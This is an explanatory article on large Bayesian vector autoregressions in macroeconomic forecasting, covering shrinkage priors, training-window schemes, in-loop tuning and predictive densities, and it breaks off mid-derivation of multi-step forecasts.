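# Recursive out-of-sample evaluation of large macroeconomic VARs: training windows, predictive densities and model size

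## Vector autoregressions, shrinkage and out-of-sample forecasting

A vector autoregression (VAR) is a model of several time series in which each variable depends on past values of all of them. The economist Christopher Sims made the case for VARs in macroeconomics in 1980, and central banks and academic economists have since used them to forecast inflation, employment, output and interest rates. For decades the typical VAR had between three and about ten variables. Researchers now estimate VARs with 20 variables, or with more than 100. To test whether the added variables improve the forecasts, they estimate each model on data up to some past date, make a forecast, add a period of data and repeat, then score all the forecasts against what happened.

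### The model and its coefficients

Stack the values of $n$ variables at date $t$ in a vector $y_t$. A VAR with $p$ lags is then

$$y_t = c + A_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + A_p y_{t-p} + u_t, \qquad u_t \sim N(0, \Sigma).$$

Here $c$ holds $n$ intercepts, each $A_k$ is an $n \times n$ matrix of coefficients, and $u_t$ is a vector of shocks with covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of $A_k$ is the coefficient on variable $j$, lagged $k$ periods, in the equation for variable $i$. Economic theory places no restrictions on these entries, so a VAR can capture almost any pattern of leads and lags, but it has many coefficients to estimate. Each equation has $np + 1$ coefficients, so the system has $n(np + 1)$. This total grows roughly in proportion to the number of lags and to the square of the number of variables.

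Bańbura, Giannone and Reichlin (2010), in *Large Bayesian Vector Auto Regressions*, compared four monthly US models with 13 lags each. The smallest contained employment, consumer prices and the federal funds rate. The second added commodity prices and monetary aggregates, for a total of seven variables, the third had 20 of the main macroeconomic indicators, and the largest had 131 series. They estimated every model on the most recent ten years of data (120 monthly observations).

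| Variables | Coefficients per equation | Coefficients in all equations | Observations per coefficient in one equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 120 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 92 | 644 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 261 | 5,220 | 0.46 |
| 131 | 1,704 | 223,224 | 0.07 |

Ordinary least squares picks the coefficients that make the squared errors in the estimation sample as small as possible. With 261 coefficients and 120 observations it can make those errors zero, and it can do so in infinitely many ways, each with different forecasts. The seven-variable model has a unique solution, but hardly a better one. A textbook case gives an idea of the damage. Suppose the regressors are independent draws from a normal distribution and the shocks have variance 1. A regression with $k$ coefficients and $T$ observations then leaves an average squared error of $1 - k/T$ in the sample, and an expected squared error on a new observation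 of

$$\frac{(T+1)(T-2)}{T(T-k-1)}.$$

For $T = 120$ and $k = 40$, the two numbers are 0.67 and 1.51. For $k = 92$, they are 0.23 and 4.41. If the four extra variables carry no information, the seven-variable equation fits the past about three times as well as the three-variable one but forecasts about three times as badly. Macroeconomic lags are persistent and correlated, so the exact figures do not carry over to a real VAR, but the extra coefficients still fit chance movements in those ten years that do not recur.

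Even a long sample can be short relative to the size of a large VAR. *Broken Adaptive Ridge in High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressions* (2026) uses 121 US series from January 1960 to December 2025, or 792 months. A VAR with 13 lags of those series would have 1,574 coefficients per equation, about twice the number of observations.

### Shrinkage and the Minnesota prior

A Bayesian VAR combines the data with a prior distribution, which describes which coefficient values are plausible before seeing the sample. The resulting estimates lie between the prior values and the least-squares values. This pull toward the prior, called shrinkage, introduces some bias but removes much of the noise.

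The standard choice goes back to work by Thomas Doan, Robert Litterman and Sims in the 1980s. Economists call it the Minnesota prior after their affiliations at the time, as Chan (2023), in *BVARs and Stochastic Volatility*, recounts. Its starting point is that many macroeconomic series behave roughly like random walks, so that next month's best forecast is this month's value plus perhaps a constant drift. In the notation of Bańbura and colleagues, the prior means and variances of the coefficients are

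$$E[(A_k)_{ij}] = \begin{cases} \delta_i & \text{if } i = j,\ k = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\quad \mathrm{Var}[(A_k)_{ij}] = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\lambda^2}{k^2} & \text{if } i = j \\[2ex] \vartheta\,\dfrac{\lambda^2}{k^2}\,\dfrac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_j^2} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Setting $\delta_i = 1$ centres the prior for variable $i$ on a random walk, while $\delta_i = 0$ centres it on white noise (unpredictable movement around a constant), which suits variables that return quickly to their average. Dividing by $k^2$ shrinks the coefficients on distant lags more strongly towards zero. The ratio $\sigma_i^2/\sigma_j^2$ corrects for units of measurement, and researchers usually estimate each $\sigma_i^2$ from the residuals of a small regression of variable $i$ on its own past. The parameter $\vartheta$, between 0 and 1, shrinks the coefficients on other variables'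 lags more than those on a variable's own lags.

The remaining hyperparameter, $\lambda$, sets the overall tightness of the prior, and smaller values make it tighter. At $\lambda = 0$ the data have no influence and every variable follows its random walk or white noise exactly. As $\lambda$ goes to infinity, the prior loses its influence and the estimates approach least squares. A common value is 0.2, the baseline in *Bayesian VARs* (Carriero, Clark and Marcellino, 2012). With $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\delta_i = 1$, the prior puts about 95% of its probability on a first own-lag coefficient between 0.6 and 1.4. The prior standard deviation for the twelfth own lag is 0.017.

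For a single coefficient, the estimate is a weighted average of the prior mean and the least-squares value. The weight on the least-squares value is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior variance and the squared standard error. If the standard error is 0.2, the estimate for the first own lag is halfway between the prior mean and the least-squares value. For the twelfth lag, the weight on the least-squares value is under 1%, so a spurious twelve-month correlation in a short sample barely affects the forecast.

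Litterman found that this kind of prior improved forecasts in a VAR with as few as six variables. In a 40-variable model, however, he did not rely on the prior alone and also excluded variables, leaving about ten in each equation. Bańbura and colleagues argued that such exclusions are unnecessary as long as $\lambda$ falls as the model grows. Their rule for choosing $\lambda$ is one of several ways to make models of different sizes comparable.

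### The conjugate prior and why it is fast

Litterman treated the shock covariance matrix $\Sigma$ as known and diagonal, which let him estimate one equation at a time. Most large VARs use a later version that gives $\Sigma$ a prior of its own. Collect all the coefficients in a matrix $B$ with $np + 1$ rows and one column per equation. The natural conjugate prior is

$$\mathrm{vec}(B) \mid \Sigma \sim N\big(\mathrm{vec}(B_0),\ \Sigma \otimes \Omega_0\big), \qquad \Sigma \sim IW(S_0, \nu_0),$$

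where vec stacks the columns of a matrix, $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of $\Sigma$ by the whole matrix $\Omega_0$, and $IW$ is the inverse Wishart, a standard distribution for covariance matrices. "Conjugate" means that the posterior, the distribution after the data have come in, has the same form as the prior. Formulas therefore deliver it directly, along with the one-step-ahead predictive density. With $Y$ holding the data and $X$ their lags, the posterior mean of the coefficients is

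$$\bar{B} = (\Omega_0^{-1} + X'X)^{-1}(\Omega_0^{-1}B_0 + X'Y).$$

When coefficients outnumber observations, $X'X$ has no inverse and least squares has no unique solution. Adding $\Omega_0^{-1}$ to $X'X$ makes it invertible, so a 131-variable VAR can be estimated on ten years of data. Bańbura and colleagues obtain the same result by appending artificial observations that encode the prior and then applying least squares to the longer dataset.

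Estimation under the conjugate prior is fast because every equation of the VAR has the same lags of the same variables on its right-hand side and the same pattern of prior uncertainty, up to a scale factor. The computer therefore inverts a single matrix, with $np + 1$ rows, for all $n$ equations. Without this symmetry, the usual algorithms have to handle all $n(np + 1)$ coefficients jointly. Carriero, Clark and Marcellino (2019), in *Large Bayesian Vector Autoregressions with Stochastic Volatility and Non-Conjugate Priors*, put the work on the order of $n^3$ operations with the symmetry and $n^6$ without it. In their example, with 125 variables and 13 lags, the joint covariance matrix has 203,250 rows and would need about 330 gigabytes of memory, whereas the shared matrix has 1,626 rows and needs about 21 megabytes.

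The drawback is that $\vartheta$ must equal 1, so the prior has to treat own lags and other variables' lags alike. A researcher who firmly believes that money growth does not help to predict employment, and therefore shrinks its lags hard in the employment equation, must shrink them just as hard in the money growth equation. This may do little harm to forecasts. In their 2012 comparison on 18 monthly US series, Carriero and colleagues found no gain from Litterman's original prior, which fixes a diagonal $\Sigma$ and shrinks other variables' lags more tightly. Chan (2021), in *Asymmetric Conjugate Priors for Large Bayesian VARs*, relaxes the restriction by rewriting the VAR as $n$ separate regressions, each with its own conjugate prior, so that own lags and other lags can be treated differently. With this method, drawing 10,000 sets of parameters for a model with 100 variables and four lags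 takes less than half a minute on a desktop computer.

The models so far assume that the shocks have the same covariance matrix at every date, which fits US history badly. Many series were volatile in the 1970s, calm from the early 1980s, and volatile again in the recession of 2007–2009 and at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Stochastic volatility lets the variance of the shocks change over time, following a random process that is estimated with the other parameters. In the simplest form, $\Sigma_t = e^{g_t}\Sigma$ with $g_t = \phi g_{t-1} + \text{noise}$, a single factor raises and lowers all variances together. A more flexible form gives each variable its own log-variance. For forecasting, the main effect is on the width of the predictive density, which can narrow in calm years and widen in turbulent ones. The single-factor form works with the conjugate prior and stays fast. The flexible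 form breaks the symmetry between equations, because the weight on each date now differs from one equation to another. The 2019 algorithm of Carriero and colleagues was meant to make such models practical by drawing the coefficients one equation at a time, which requires computation of order $n^4$. Carriero, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Corrigendum to “Large Bayesian vector autoregressions with stochastic volatility and non-conjugate priors”*, report that this algorithm wrongly left a piece of information out of the distributions for the coefficients, and supply a corrected algorithm of the same order.

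### FRED-MD and FRED-QD

Many US studies take their data from FRED-MD and FRED-QD, two free databases that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis maintains. Michael McCracken and Serena Ng designed both so that researchers could compare methods on standard data without each having to assemble and splice the series. FRED-MD is monthly and starts in January 1959. It has no quarterly series, so it lacks gross domestic product and the rest of the national accounts. FRED-QD (McCracken and Ng, 2021) is quarterly and has 248 series in 14 groups, including the national accounts, prices, interest rates, housing and the balance sheets of households and firms. Both databases follow the coverage of earlier collections by James Stock and Mark Watson. The 131 series of Bańbura and colleagues came from one of those collections, so the large VARs of 2010 and those of today use broadly similar data.

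The series in FRED-MD and FRED-QD change over time. FRED-MD had 128 series when McCracken and Ng described it and now has 126. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Changes to FRED-MD*, the bank replaced four producer price series in March 2016 because the Bureau of Labor Statistics had discontinued them, and removed seven survey series in June 2016 at the request of their owner, the Institute for Supply Management. FRED-QD has also changed, and had 245 series in April 2026 according to *FRED-QD* (2026), part of the documentation for the forecasting package macroforecast. Two papers that both report a VAR "on FRED-MD" may therefore have used different variables. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by naming the vintage, meaning the dataset as it stood in a given month. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *FRED-MD and FRED-QD* page offers monthly vintages of FRED-MD from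 August 1999 and of FRED-QD from May 2018, which also let researchers use the figures as they were before later revisions.

### Levels or growth rates

Employment, prices and output trend upward, and a forecaster must decide whether to model their levels (usually in logarithms) or their growth rates. The prior mean depends on this choice, with $\delta_i = 1$ for a trending variable in levels and $\delta_i = 0$ for its growth rate. Modeling levels preserves long-run relationships between variables, such as consumption and income growing together, which differencing removes, but growth rates are more robust when trends shift.

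Carriero and colleagues (2012) ran the same monthly VAR both ways and converted the forecasts to common units before comparing them. On average, using growth rates lowered the root mean squared error by only 0.37% and worsened the density score by only 0.75 (log points times 100). Growth rates gave the better point forecast in just 36.6% of the combinations of variable and horizon, but their forecasts were much better for a few variables at long horizons, including weekly hours and the federal funds rate.

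The levels model's performance also depended on two additions to the Minnesota prior, both favouring persistent behaviour. One pulls each variable's forecast towards its recent average. The other favours either a system that stays near its starting values or one that wanders without drift. Without such additions, a VAR in levels tends to explain too much of the past as a predictable path away from its starting point. When Carriero and colleagues removed them, the levels model's errors rose to about 11% above those of the growth-rate model. Growth rates are therefore the better choice with the plain Minnesota prior.

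Using growth rates still leaves open how many times to difference the data. FRED-QD lists a suggested transformation for each series, chosen from seven options: no change, first or second differences, the logarithm, first or second differences of the logarithm, and the change in the growth rate. The suggested transformation for prices differences them twice, which amounts to modelling changes in inflation. McCracken and Ng, who forecast with a few common factors extracted from the database rather than with a VAR, usually predicted prices better when they used unit root tests (tests for random-walk behaviour) to choose the transformations. The original suggestions more often did better for real and financial series. Two studies of the same variables can therefore differ in accuracy because of their transformations, even if they use the same prior.

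### Judging forecasts out of sample

Fit to past data cannot settle whether a larger VAR is better. Adding a variable never worsens the least-squares fit, and with enough variables the fit is perfect whatever their merit. The remedy is to score a model only on outcomes that played no part in its estimation. One forecast would prove little, since any model can be lucky once, so researchers repeat the exercise from hundreds of starting dates. In outline:

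1. Estimate the model on data up to the first forecast origin, the last date whose data the model may use.
2. Forecast every horizon of interest, say 1 to 12 months ahead, and store the results.
3. Advance the forecast origin by one period.
4. Re-estimate the model on the updated sample and forecast again, repeating steps 3 and 4 until the data run out.
5. Score each stored forecast against the outcome for its date.
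6. Compare the average scores with those of rival models for the same variables, horizons and dates.

*Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels* (2026) uses an expanding window of quarterly data. Its first sample runs from 1960 to the end of 1999, and it forecasts up to four quarters ahead before adding the next quarter to the sample. Other studies keep the sample length fixed by dropping the oldest period at each step, as Bańbura and colleagues did with ten-year windows. Models need not be re-estimated at every forecast origin. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026), a review with a worked example, re-estimates its models each December and holds the coefficients fixed for the next 12 monthly origins, while still updating the data used for the forecasts.

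A researcher who tries twenty values of the tightness parameter $\lambda$ and reports the one with the best forecasts has used the outcomes to choose the model, so the evaluation is no longer fully out-of-sample. Bańbura and colleagues guarded against this by setting $\lambda$ on data from 1960 to 1969 and keeping it fixed afterwards. They aligned the forecast origins so that every horizon covers the same target months, January 1971 to December 2003, which gives 396 forecasts per variable at each horizon. Producing these forecasts requires estimating each model 407 times, including the one with 223,224 coefficients.

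## Expanding, rolling and fixed training windows

Every pass through this loop needs a training sample, and forecasters have to decide where it starts and how often to update it. Number the observations from 1 to $T$ and call the first forecast origin $R$. For a forecast made at a later origin $t$, there are three standard schemes:

- A fixed window uses observations $1$ to $R$ at every origin. The forecaster estimates the coefficients once and afterwards updates only the data that enter the forecasts.
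- An expanding window, also called the recursive scheme, uses observations $1$ to $t$.
- A rolling window uses observations $t-R+1$ to $t$, so its length is always $R$.

*Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels* uses an expanding window that starts with 160 quarters of data on 20 series, from 1960Q1 to 1999Q4. The table compares the expanding window's training samples with those of a fixed window and a 160-quarter rolling window.

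| Forecast origin | Fixed | Expanding | Rolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999Q4 | 1960Q1–1999Q4 | 1960Q1–1999Q4 | 1960Q1–1999Q4 |
| 2008Q4 | 1960Q1–1999Q4 | 1960Q1–2008Q4 | 1969Q1–2008Q4 |
| 2024Q2 | 1960Q1–1999Q4 | 1960Q1–2024Q2 | 1984Q3–2024Q2 |

The fixed window requires the least computation, but by 2024 its coefficients would be nearly 25 years out of date. Re-estimating once a year is a compromise between the fixed and expanding schemes.

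A forecast from origin $t$ at horizon $h$ is for date $t+h$, so the last origin with a known outcome is $T-h$. If every horizon starts from origin $R$, horizon $h$ has $T-h-R+1$ forecasts. The dynamic-factor study has data to 2024Q3, so its one-quarter forecasts can start from 99 origins (1999Q4 to 2024Q2) and its four-quarter forecasts from 96 (1999Q4 to 2023Q3).

In their 2012 study, Carriero and colleagues used the same forecast origins, December 1985 to March 2009, for every horizon. Their one-month forecasts therefore cover January 1986 to April 2009, and their 12-month forecasts cover December 1986 to March 2010. Bańbura and colleagues instead kept the target months the same, so their 12-month forecast for a given month starts 11 months earlier than their one-month forecast for the same month. Using the same target months makes scores easier to compare across horizons, because they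 all refer to the same outcomes.

A VAR's training sample has to start later than its data, because the earliest observations are needed as lags. Carriero and colleagues had data from January 1973, but their first training sample begins in February 1974 because the longest lags use up the first 13 months. They kept this start date for models with fewer lags too, since otherwise a difference in accuracy between two lag lengths might have come from the extra data.

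### Old data: less noise, more bias

A longer window makes the estimates less noisy. But if the economy has changed, older data pull the estimates towards conditions that no longer hold. The simplest example is a series that fluctuates around a mean with shocks of variance 1. Suppose the mean stayed at one level for 80 quarters, then shifted by $\delta$, and has stayed at the new level for 40 quarters. A forecaster who averages all 120 quarters gets an estimate with variance $1/120$, but two-thirds of the data come from before the shift, so the estimate misses the current mean by $2\delta/3$ on average. Its expected squared error is

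$$\frac{4\delta^2}{9} + \frac{1}{120}.$$

The average of the last 40 quarters has no bias and a variance of $1/40$, so its expected squared error is 0.025 whatever the size of the shift.

For a shift of 0.5, half a standard deviation of the shocks, the expected squared error is about 0.119 with all the data and 0.025 with the last 40 quarters. For a shift of 0.1, it is about 0.013 with all the data and still 0.025 with the last 40 quarters, so the longer window is better even though most of its data come from before the shift. The two windows have the same expected squared error at a shift of about 0.19.

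This example favours the rolling window because its 40-quarter length happens to equal the time since the shift. If only 20 quarters had passed since a shift of 0.5, half of the window would contain data from before the shift, and its expected squared error would be about 0.088.

The choice of window also matters less for forecast errors than for the estimated mean, because next quarter's shock adds 1 to the expected squared error under either scheme. With a shift of 0.5, the totals are 1.119 and 1.025, a difference of about 8%. With a shift of 0.1, the difference is about 1%.

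A short window increases forecast error more in a VAR because there are more coefficients to estimate. With least squares, 40 coefficients and independent normal regressors, as in the textbook case above, the expected squared forecast error in an unchanging economy is 1.51 with 120 observations and 1.20 with 240. Shrinkage reduces this estimation error, but the amount of shrinkage depends on the window length. In the earlier Minnesota prior example, the data and the prior have equal weight for the first own lag. If the expanding window later triples in length, the squared standard error falls to about a third, and the weight on the data rises to 75%. With a rolling window, the weights stay roughly equal. The two schemes therefore differ in how much they shrink the coefficients as well as in the data they use, unless the forecaster adjusts $\lambda$.

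### A direct comparison on US data

Carriero and colleagues compared the two schemes on their 18 monthly US series, including unemployment, payrolls, consumer prices, industrial production, housing starts, stock prices, the oil price and interest rates. Their baseline was a VAR in levels with 13 lags and $\lambda = 0.2$, estimated on an expanding window that grew from 143 to 422 months. They then estimated the same model on a rolling window of 11 years, roughly the length of the first expanding sample. Each equation has 235 coefficients, so the rolling model always had far fewer observations than coefficients and depended heavily on its prior.

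The expanding and rolling windows performed similarly on average, particularly for point forecasts. Across combinations of variable and horizon, the expanding window did relatively better for point forecasts and the rolling window for predictive densities. The rolling window helped most with the federal funds rate, where it substantially improved both point forecasts and predictive densities.

Carriero and colleagues suggest that changing volatility may explain why the 11-year window gives better predictive densities. Their VAR assumes that the shocks have the same variance at every date, so its estimate of that variance is roughly an average over the training sample. In the 1990s, an expanding window that starts in 1974 still includes the turbulent 1970s and early 1980s, which makes the predictive densities too wide. The 11-year window has dropped those years by the mid-1990s.

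A stylised calculation illustrates the size of this effect. Suppose the standard deviation of the shocks fell from 2 to 1 at the end of 1985, while every coefficient stayed the same. By the end of 1996, the rolling window contains only calm months, and its estimated variance is about 1. The expanding window contains 143 turbulent months and 132 calm ones, so its estimated variance is about 2.56. The expanding window's 95% forecast interval is then 60% too wide and would contain about 99.8% of outcomes. Its log score, the logarithm of the predictive density at the realised value, is on average about 0.17 lower than the rolling window's. The point forecasts are unbiased under both schemes.

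The advantage can reverse when turbulence returns. If the standard deviation jumped back to 2 in the next month, the rolling model's expected log score would be about 0.81 below the best attainable, while the expanding model's would be only 0.06 below it. A density that is much too narrow lowers the expected score more than one that is somewhat too wide. How well a rolling window scores therefore depends on whether the evaluation sample is mostly calm years after a turbulent period or also includes new crises.

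The volatility explanation fits the US results, since a rolling window should have improved the point forecasts as well if the coefficients had shifted. But Carriero and colleagues did not test it there by adding stochastic volatility to the model. If they are right, a rolling window should help a VAR less when the model already lets the shock variances change. For the federal funds rate, they suggest instead that the rolling window may help by dropping data from earlier monetary policy regimes. A change of regime can alter the coefficients, which would explain why the point forecasts of that rate improved too.

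The rolling window did somewhat better in Canada, France and the United Kingdom, with nine series per country. Average root mean squared errors were about 2% lower for Canada and France and 3% lower for the UK. Average log scores were 0.05 to 0.11 higher, and the rolling window had the better score in 71% to 91% of the combinations of variable and horizon.

Other evidence is less favourable to rolling windows. *Forecasting with Small Macroeconomic VARs in the Presence of Instabilities* (Clark and McCracken, 2007) compared 86 forecasting methods on 18 three-variable VARs, each with a measure of output, a measure of inflation and a short-term interest rate. Rolling windows of 60 quarters consistently ranked among the worst methods, while Bayesian shrinkage and averaging across models ranked among the best.

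Discounted least squares, which keeps all the data but gives old observations less weight, also ranked near the bottom. Clark and McCracken multiplied the weight on each observation by 0.99 every quarter in the output equation and by 0.95 in the inflation and interest rate equations. An observation loses half its weight in about 17 years at the first rate and in just over three years at the second. They point out that discounting and rolling windows both reduce the effective amount of data for every coefficient, including those that have not changed. Most of their VARs had no prior to limit the resulting noise, which may be one reason their rolling windows did so much worse than those of Carriero and colleagues.

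Hassler and Pohle (2019), in *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity*, found that a medium-sized rolling window seemed to give the best forecasts of inflation and of the volatility of asset returns. However, they forecast each series from its own past, so their models had far fewer coefficients than a VAR.

### Choosing a window, or averaging several

Forecasters often set the length of a rolling window by convention, for example at ten years. Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2014), in *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters*, propose choosing it from the data at each origin. They consider a single regression that predicts $y_{t+h}$ from a vector of variables $x_t$, with coefficients that drift smoothly over time. The best window makes the following quantity as small as possible:

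$$\big[(\hat\beta_R - \beta_T)'x_T\big]^2.$$

Here $\hat\beta_R$ is the least-squares estimate from the last $R$ observations and $\beta_T$ is the true current coefficient vector. The expression is the squared difference between the forecasts made with the estimated and the true coefficients.

Since nobody knows $\beta_T$, Inoue and colleagues replace it with an estimate from a longer preliminary window, in which each coefficient follows a straight line over time. This line lets them estimate the coefficients at the end of the sample, whereas $\hat\beta_R$ estimates something closer to their average over the window. In practice the method has two steps:

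1. Test whether the coefficients are constant. If the test does not reject constancy, use all the data.
2. Otherwise, choose the preliminary window by cross-validation, which compares candidate windows by how well they would have forecast past data. Then pick the value of $R$ that minimises the criterion.

They prove that the best window grows in proportion to $T^{2/3}$. The earlier example gives an intuition if the mean drifts steadily by a total of $\delta$ over the sample instead of jumping. The average of the last $R$ quarters then lags behind the current mean by about $\delta R/(2T)$, and its expected squared error is roughly

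$$\frac{1}{R} + \frac{\delta^2R^2}{4T^2}, \qquad \text{which is smallest at } R = \left(\frac{2T^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

With $T = 120$ and $\delta = 1$, the best window is about 31 quarters. If the same total drift takes 240 quarters, it is about 49. Slower change therefore justifies a longer window, but the best window grows less than proportionally with the sample.

The method tended to improve on conventional choices in forecasts of US output growth and inflation, with larger gains for output growth. Inoue and colleagues attribute this difference to greater variation in the coefficients of the output equations.

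The method is hard to apply to a large VAR. It relies on least squares, so it needs more observations than coefficients, and its theory rules out random walks, which are common in VARs in levels. The first step is also fragile. Clark and McCracken note that tests for breaks in VARs can have low power and unreliable error rates in typical quarterly samples, so they doubt that windows based on estimated break dates would improve forecasts in practice.

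A simpler option is to average the forecasts from several windows. In the mean-shift example, the equal-weighted average of the long-window and short-window estimates has a bias of $\delta/3$ and a variance of 0.0125. The table gives the expected squared error of each estimate.

| Shift in the mean | All 120 quarters | Last 40 quarters | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.008 | 0.025 | 0.013 |
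| 0.1 | 0.013 | 0.025 | 0.014 |
| 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.025 | 0.017 |
| 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.025 | 0.040 |

The average beats both windows for shifts between about 0.11 and 0.34. Outside that range it is second best but avoids the worst outcomes. It also does not require the forecaster to detect or date a break. With either method, the forecaster must fix the rule before seeing the outcomes, because trying many windows and reporting the best one would bias the evaluation.

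### Tuning the prior and the lags inside the loop

The tightness $\lambda$ and the number of lags raise a similar problem. A forecaster can set them once and keep them, or choose them again at each origin from the data available at that point. Carriero and colleagues did the latter by maximising the marginal likelihood. This is the density that the model assigns to the training sample before estimation, averaged over all the coefficient values that the prior allows. Its logarithm is a sum of one-step-ahead log scores:

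$$\log p(y_1, \dots, y_t) = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \log p(y_s \mid y_1, \dots, y_{s-1}).$$

Maximising the marginal likelihood amounts to choosing the settings that forecast best within the training sample. Unlike the least-squares fit, the marginal likelihood does not automatically rise when variables or lags are added. With the conjugate prior it has an explicit formula, so a computer can quickly compare many settings at each forecast origin.

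With an expanding window, the best of 16 values of $\lambda$ between 0.01 and 5 was 0.15 at every origin. Using it instead of 0.2 lowered the root mean squared error by only 1.4% on average. The number of lags mattered more. The selected number was three for the first 25% of the origins, four for the next 25% and 13 for the second half, with a median gain of about 3% over a constant 13 lags. When both settings were chosen together, the best $\lambda$ was 0.2 in roughly the first half of the evaluation and 0.15 in the second, probably because a model with three or four lags has fewer coefficients and needs less shrinkage.

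The chosen settings varied more with a rolling window. The best number of lags began at 3, rose to 6 or 7 in the mid-1990s, sometimes reached 12, and ended at 9. Choosing the lags this way still improved accuracy in about 82% of the combinations of variable and horizon, by an average of 2%.

Although these gains are small, the default settings may still reflect hindsight. Carriero and colleagues observe that the usual values probably work well partly because earlier researchers chose them for their forecasting performance. Some of that evidence may come from the same years that a new study uses for evaluation. Re-selecting $\lambda$ at each origin reduces this problem, but the researcher still chooses the range of candidates and the form of the prior.

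Machine-learning studies usually set aside a separate period for tuning. In *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025) forecast the distribution of monthly changes in US unemployment from 130 predictors. They use neural networks instead of a VAR, but their training window also expands by one month at a time. They compare thousands of combinations of network design and shrinkage over a validation period covering the 1980s and 1990s. They then use the best combination throughout the test period, from 2000 to 2024, but re-estimate the network's coefficients every month.

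The validation scores are biased in the model's favour because they determined its settings. Comparing the validation and test periods gives an idea of the size of this bias. For the 95th percentile of the change in unemployment, the level of complexity that did best in the validation period reduced the forecast loss by about 20% in that period and about 17% in the test period, relative to a forecast that ignores the predictors. A slightly more complex model would have reduced the test loss by 29%, but nobody could have known this in advance. Models with no shrinkage did worse than the forecast that ignores the predictors in both periods, with losses 36% and 30% higher.

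Chi and colleagues expect validation and test scores to differ little when there are few settings to choose and the economy does not change much. Validation requires setting aside years of outcomes, two decades in their case, while using the marginal likelihood does not. But validation can use the forecaster's preferred loss function and horizon, while the marginal likelihood measures one-step-ahead density forecasts of all the variables together.

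### The cost of re-estimating at every origin

With a conjugate prior, re-estimation at each origin requires little more than inverting one matrix. Models with flexible stochastic volatility need much more computation because there is no formula for their posterior. Researchers usually approximate it with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which simulates a long sequence of parameter values. *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels* used 200,000 draws for its full-sample estimates, including 30,000 initial draws to let the simulation settle. If each of the 99 origins required as many, one model would need about 20 million draws, and the study compares nine models.

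Starting each estimation from the previous solution can save time, because the new solution should be close to it. Chi and colleagues train their networks with 500 passes through the data at the first origin and 100 at each later one.

Chopin, Fulop and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian inference, on-line forecasting and model choice for large VAR models*, go further and update the posterior without starting a new simulation each time. Their method begins with an ordinary MCMC run on an initial training sample. From this run they keep 7,500 sets of parameters, $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_{7500}$, each with a weight of 1. When a new observation arrives, each weight changes according to how well that set predicted it:

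$$w_{i,t} = w_{i,t-1} \times p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, \theta_i).$$

The average of these densities, using the old weights, is the model's one-step-ahead predictive density at the realised value, so the update also produces the score for each date. With stochastic volatility, the density for a given $\theta_i$ has no formula either, so the algorithm estimates it by simulating 300 possible volatility values for each variable.

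After a while, a few parameter sets have nearly all the weight. When the weights become too uneven, the algorithm draws starting points from the parameter sets in proportion to their weights and runs MCMC from there, using all the data so far. In a test on artificial data with four variables, the algorithm did this about once every five periods, so 640 periods needed roughly 130 runs instead of 640 full re-estimations. Each run still takes longer as the sample grows.

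The method does not yet suit the largest VARs, because the weights become uneven much faster when there are many parameters. Chopin and colleagues therefore test only small systems. For the US, they use six monthly series, train the models on 1980 to 1999 and score them from January 2000 to March 2021. By the end, the models with stochastic volatility had a cumulative log score about 2.17 higher than a model with nearly constant volatility. Versions with two, four and six lags ended with scores within 0.10 of one another.

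Simulation noise makes such small differences hard to interpret. In the test on artificial data, 20 runs of the same model on the same data gave cumulative log scores with a variance of about 8 by the end (a standard deviation of 2.8). The US evaluation is shorter, at 255 months, so its noise may be smaller, but a difference of 0.10 is still too small to rank the lag lengths. Confirming the gap of 2.17 would require repeated runs.

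## Producing one-step and multi-step predictive densities

Re-estimating a model at forecast origin $t$ yields a posterior distribution for its parameters. The researcher then has to turn this posterior into a predictive density, the probability distribution of the variables' future values. Let $\theta$ stand for all the parameters and $Y_t$ for the data up to the origin. The predictive density for the next $H$ periods is

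$$p(y_{t+1}, \dots, y_{t+H} \mid Y_t) = \int p(y_{t+1}, \dots, y_{t+H} \mid Y_t, \theta)\; p(\theta \mid Y_t)\, d\theta.$$

The first density under the integral is conditional on the parameters, so its spread comes only from future shocks. The posterior $p(\theta \mid Y_t)$ weights each possible $\theta$ by its plausibility given the data. As Karlsson (2012) points out in *Forecasting with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions*, the predictive density therefore accounts for uncertain parameters as well as future shocks. Stochastic volatility adds another source of spread, because the size of future shocks is also uncertain.

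Parameter uncertainty can be a large part of total forecast uncertainty. In the textbook regression with 40 coefficients and 120 observations, the expected squared forecast error was 1.51, of which the shock contributed 1. A density that treated the estimated coefficients as exact would have a variance about a third too small.

### One step ahead

With the conjugate prior, the integral has an explicit solution one step ahead. Let $x_t$ hold a 1 for the intercept and the latest $p$ values of every variable, and let $\bar\Omega = (\Omega_0^{-1} + X'X)^{-1}$. If $\Sigma$ were known, next period's values would be normal:

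$$y_{t+1} \mid \Sigma, Y_t \sim N\big(\bar{B}'x_t,\ (1 + x_t'\bar\Omega x_t)\,\Sigma\big).$$

The 1 in the covariance comes from next period's shocks, and $x_t'\bar\Omega x_t$ comes from uncertainty about the coefficients. $\Sigma$ is also uncertain, and averaging the normal density over its inverse Wishart posterior gives a Student-t density with the same centre but fatter tails. With the prior of Carriero and colleagues, this density has at least 146 degrees of freedom even for their shortest training sample of 143 months, so it is almost normal.

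This solution works because $y_{t+1}$ is linear in the coefficients. Two steps ahead, a VAR with one lag gives

$$y_{t+2} = c + A_1(c + A_1y_t + u_{t+1}) + u_{t+2}.$$

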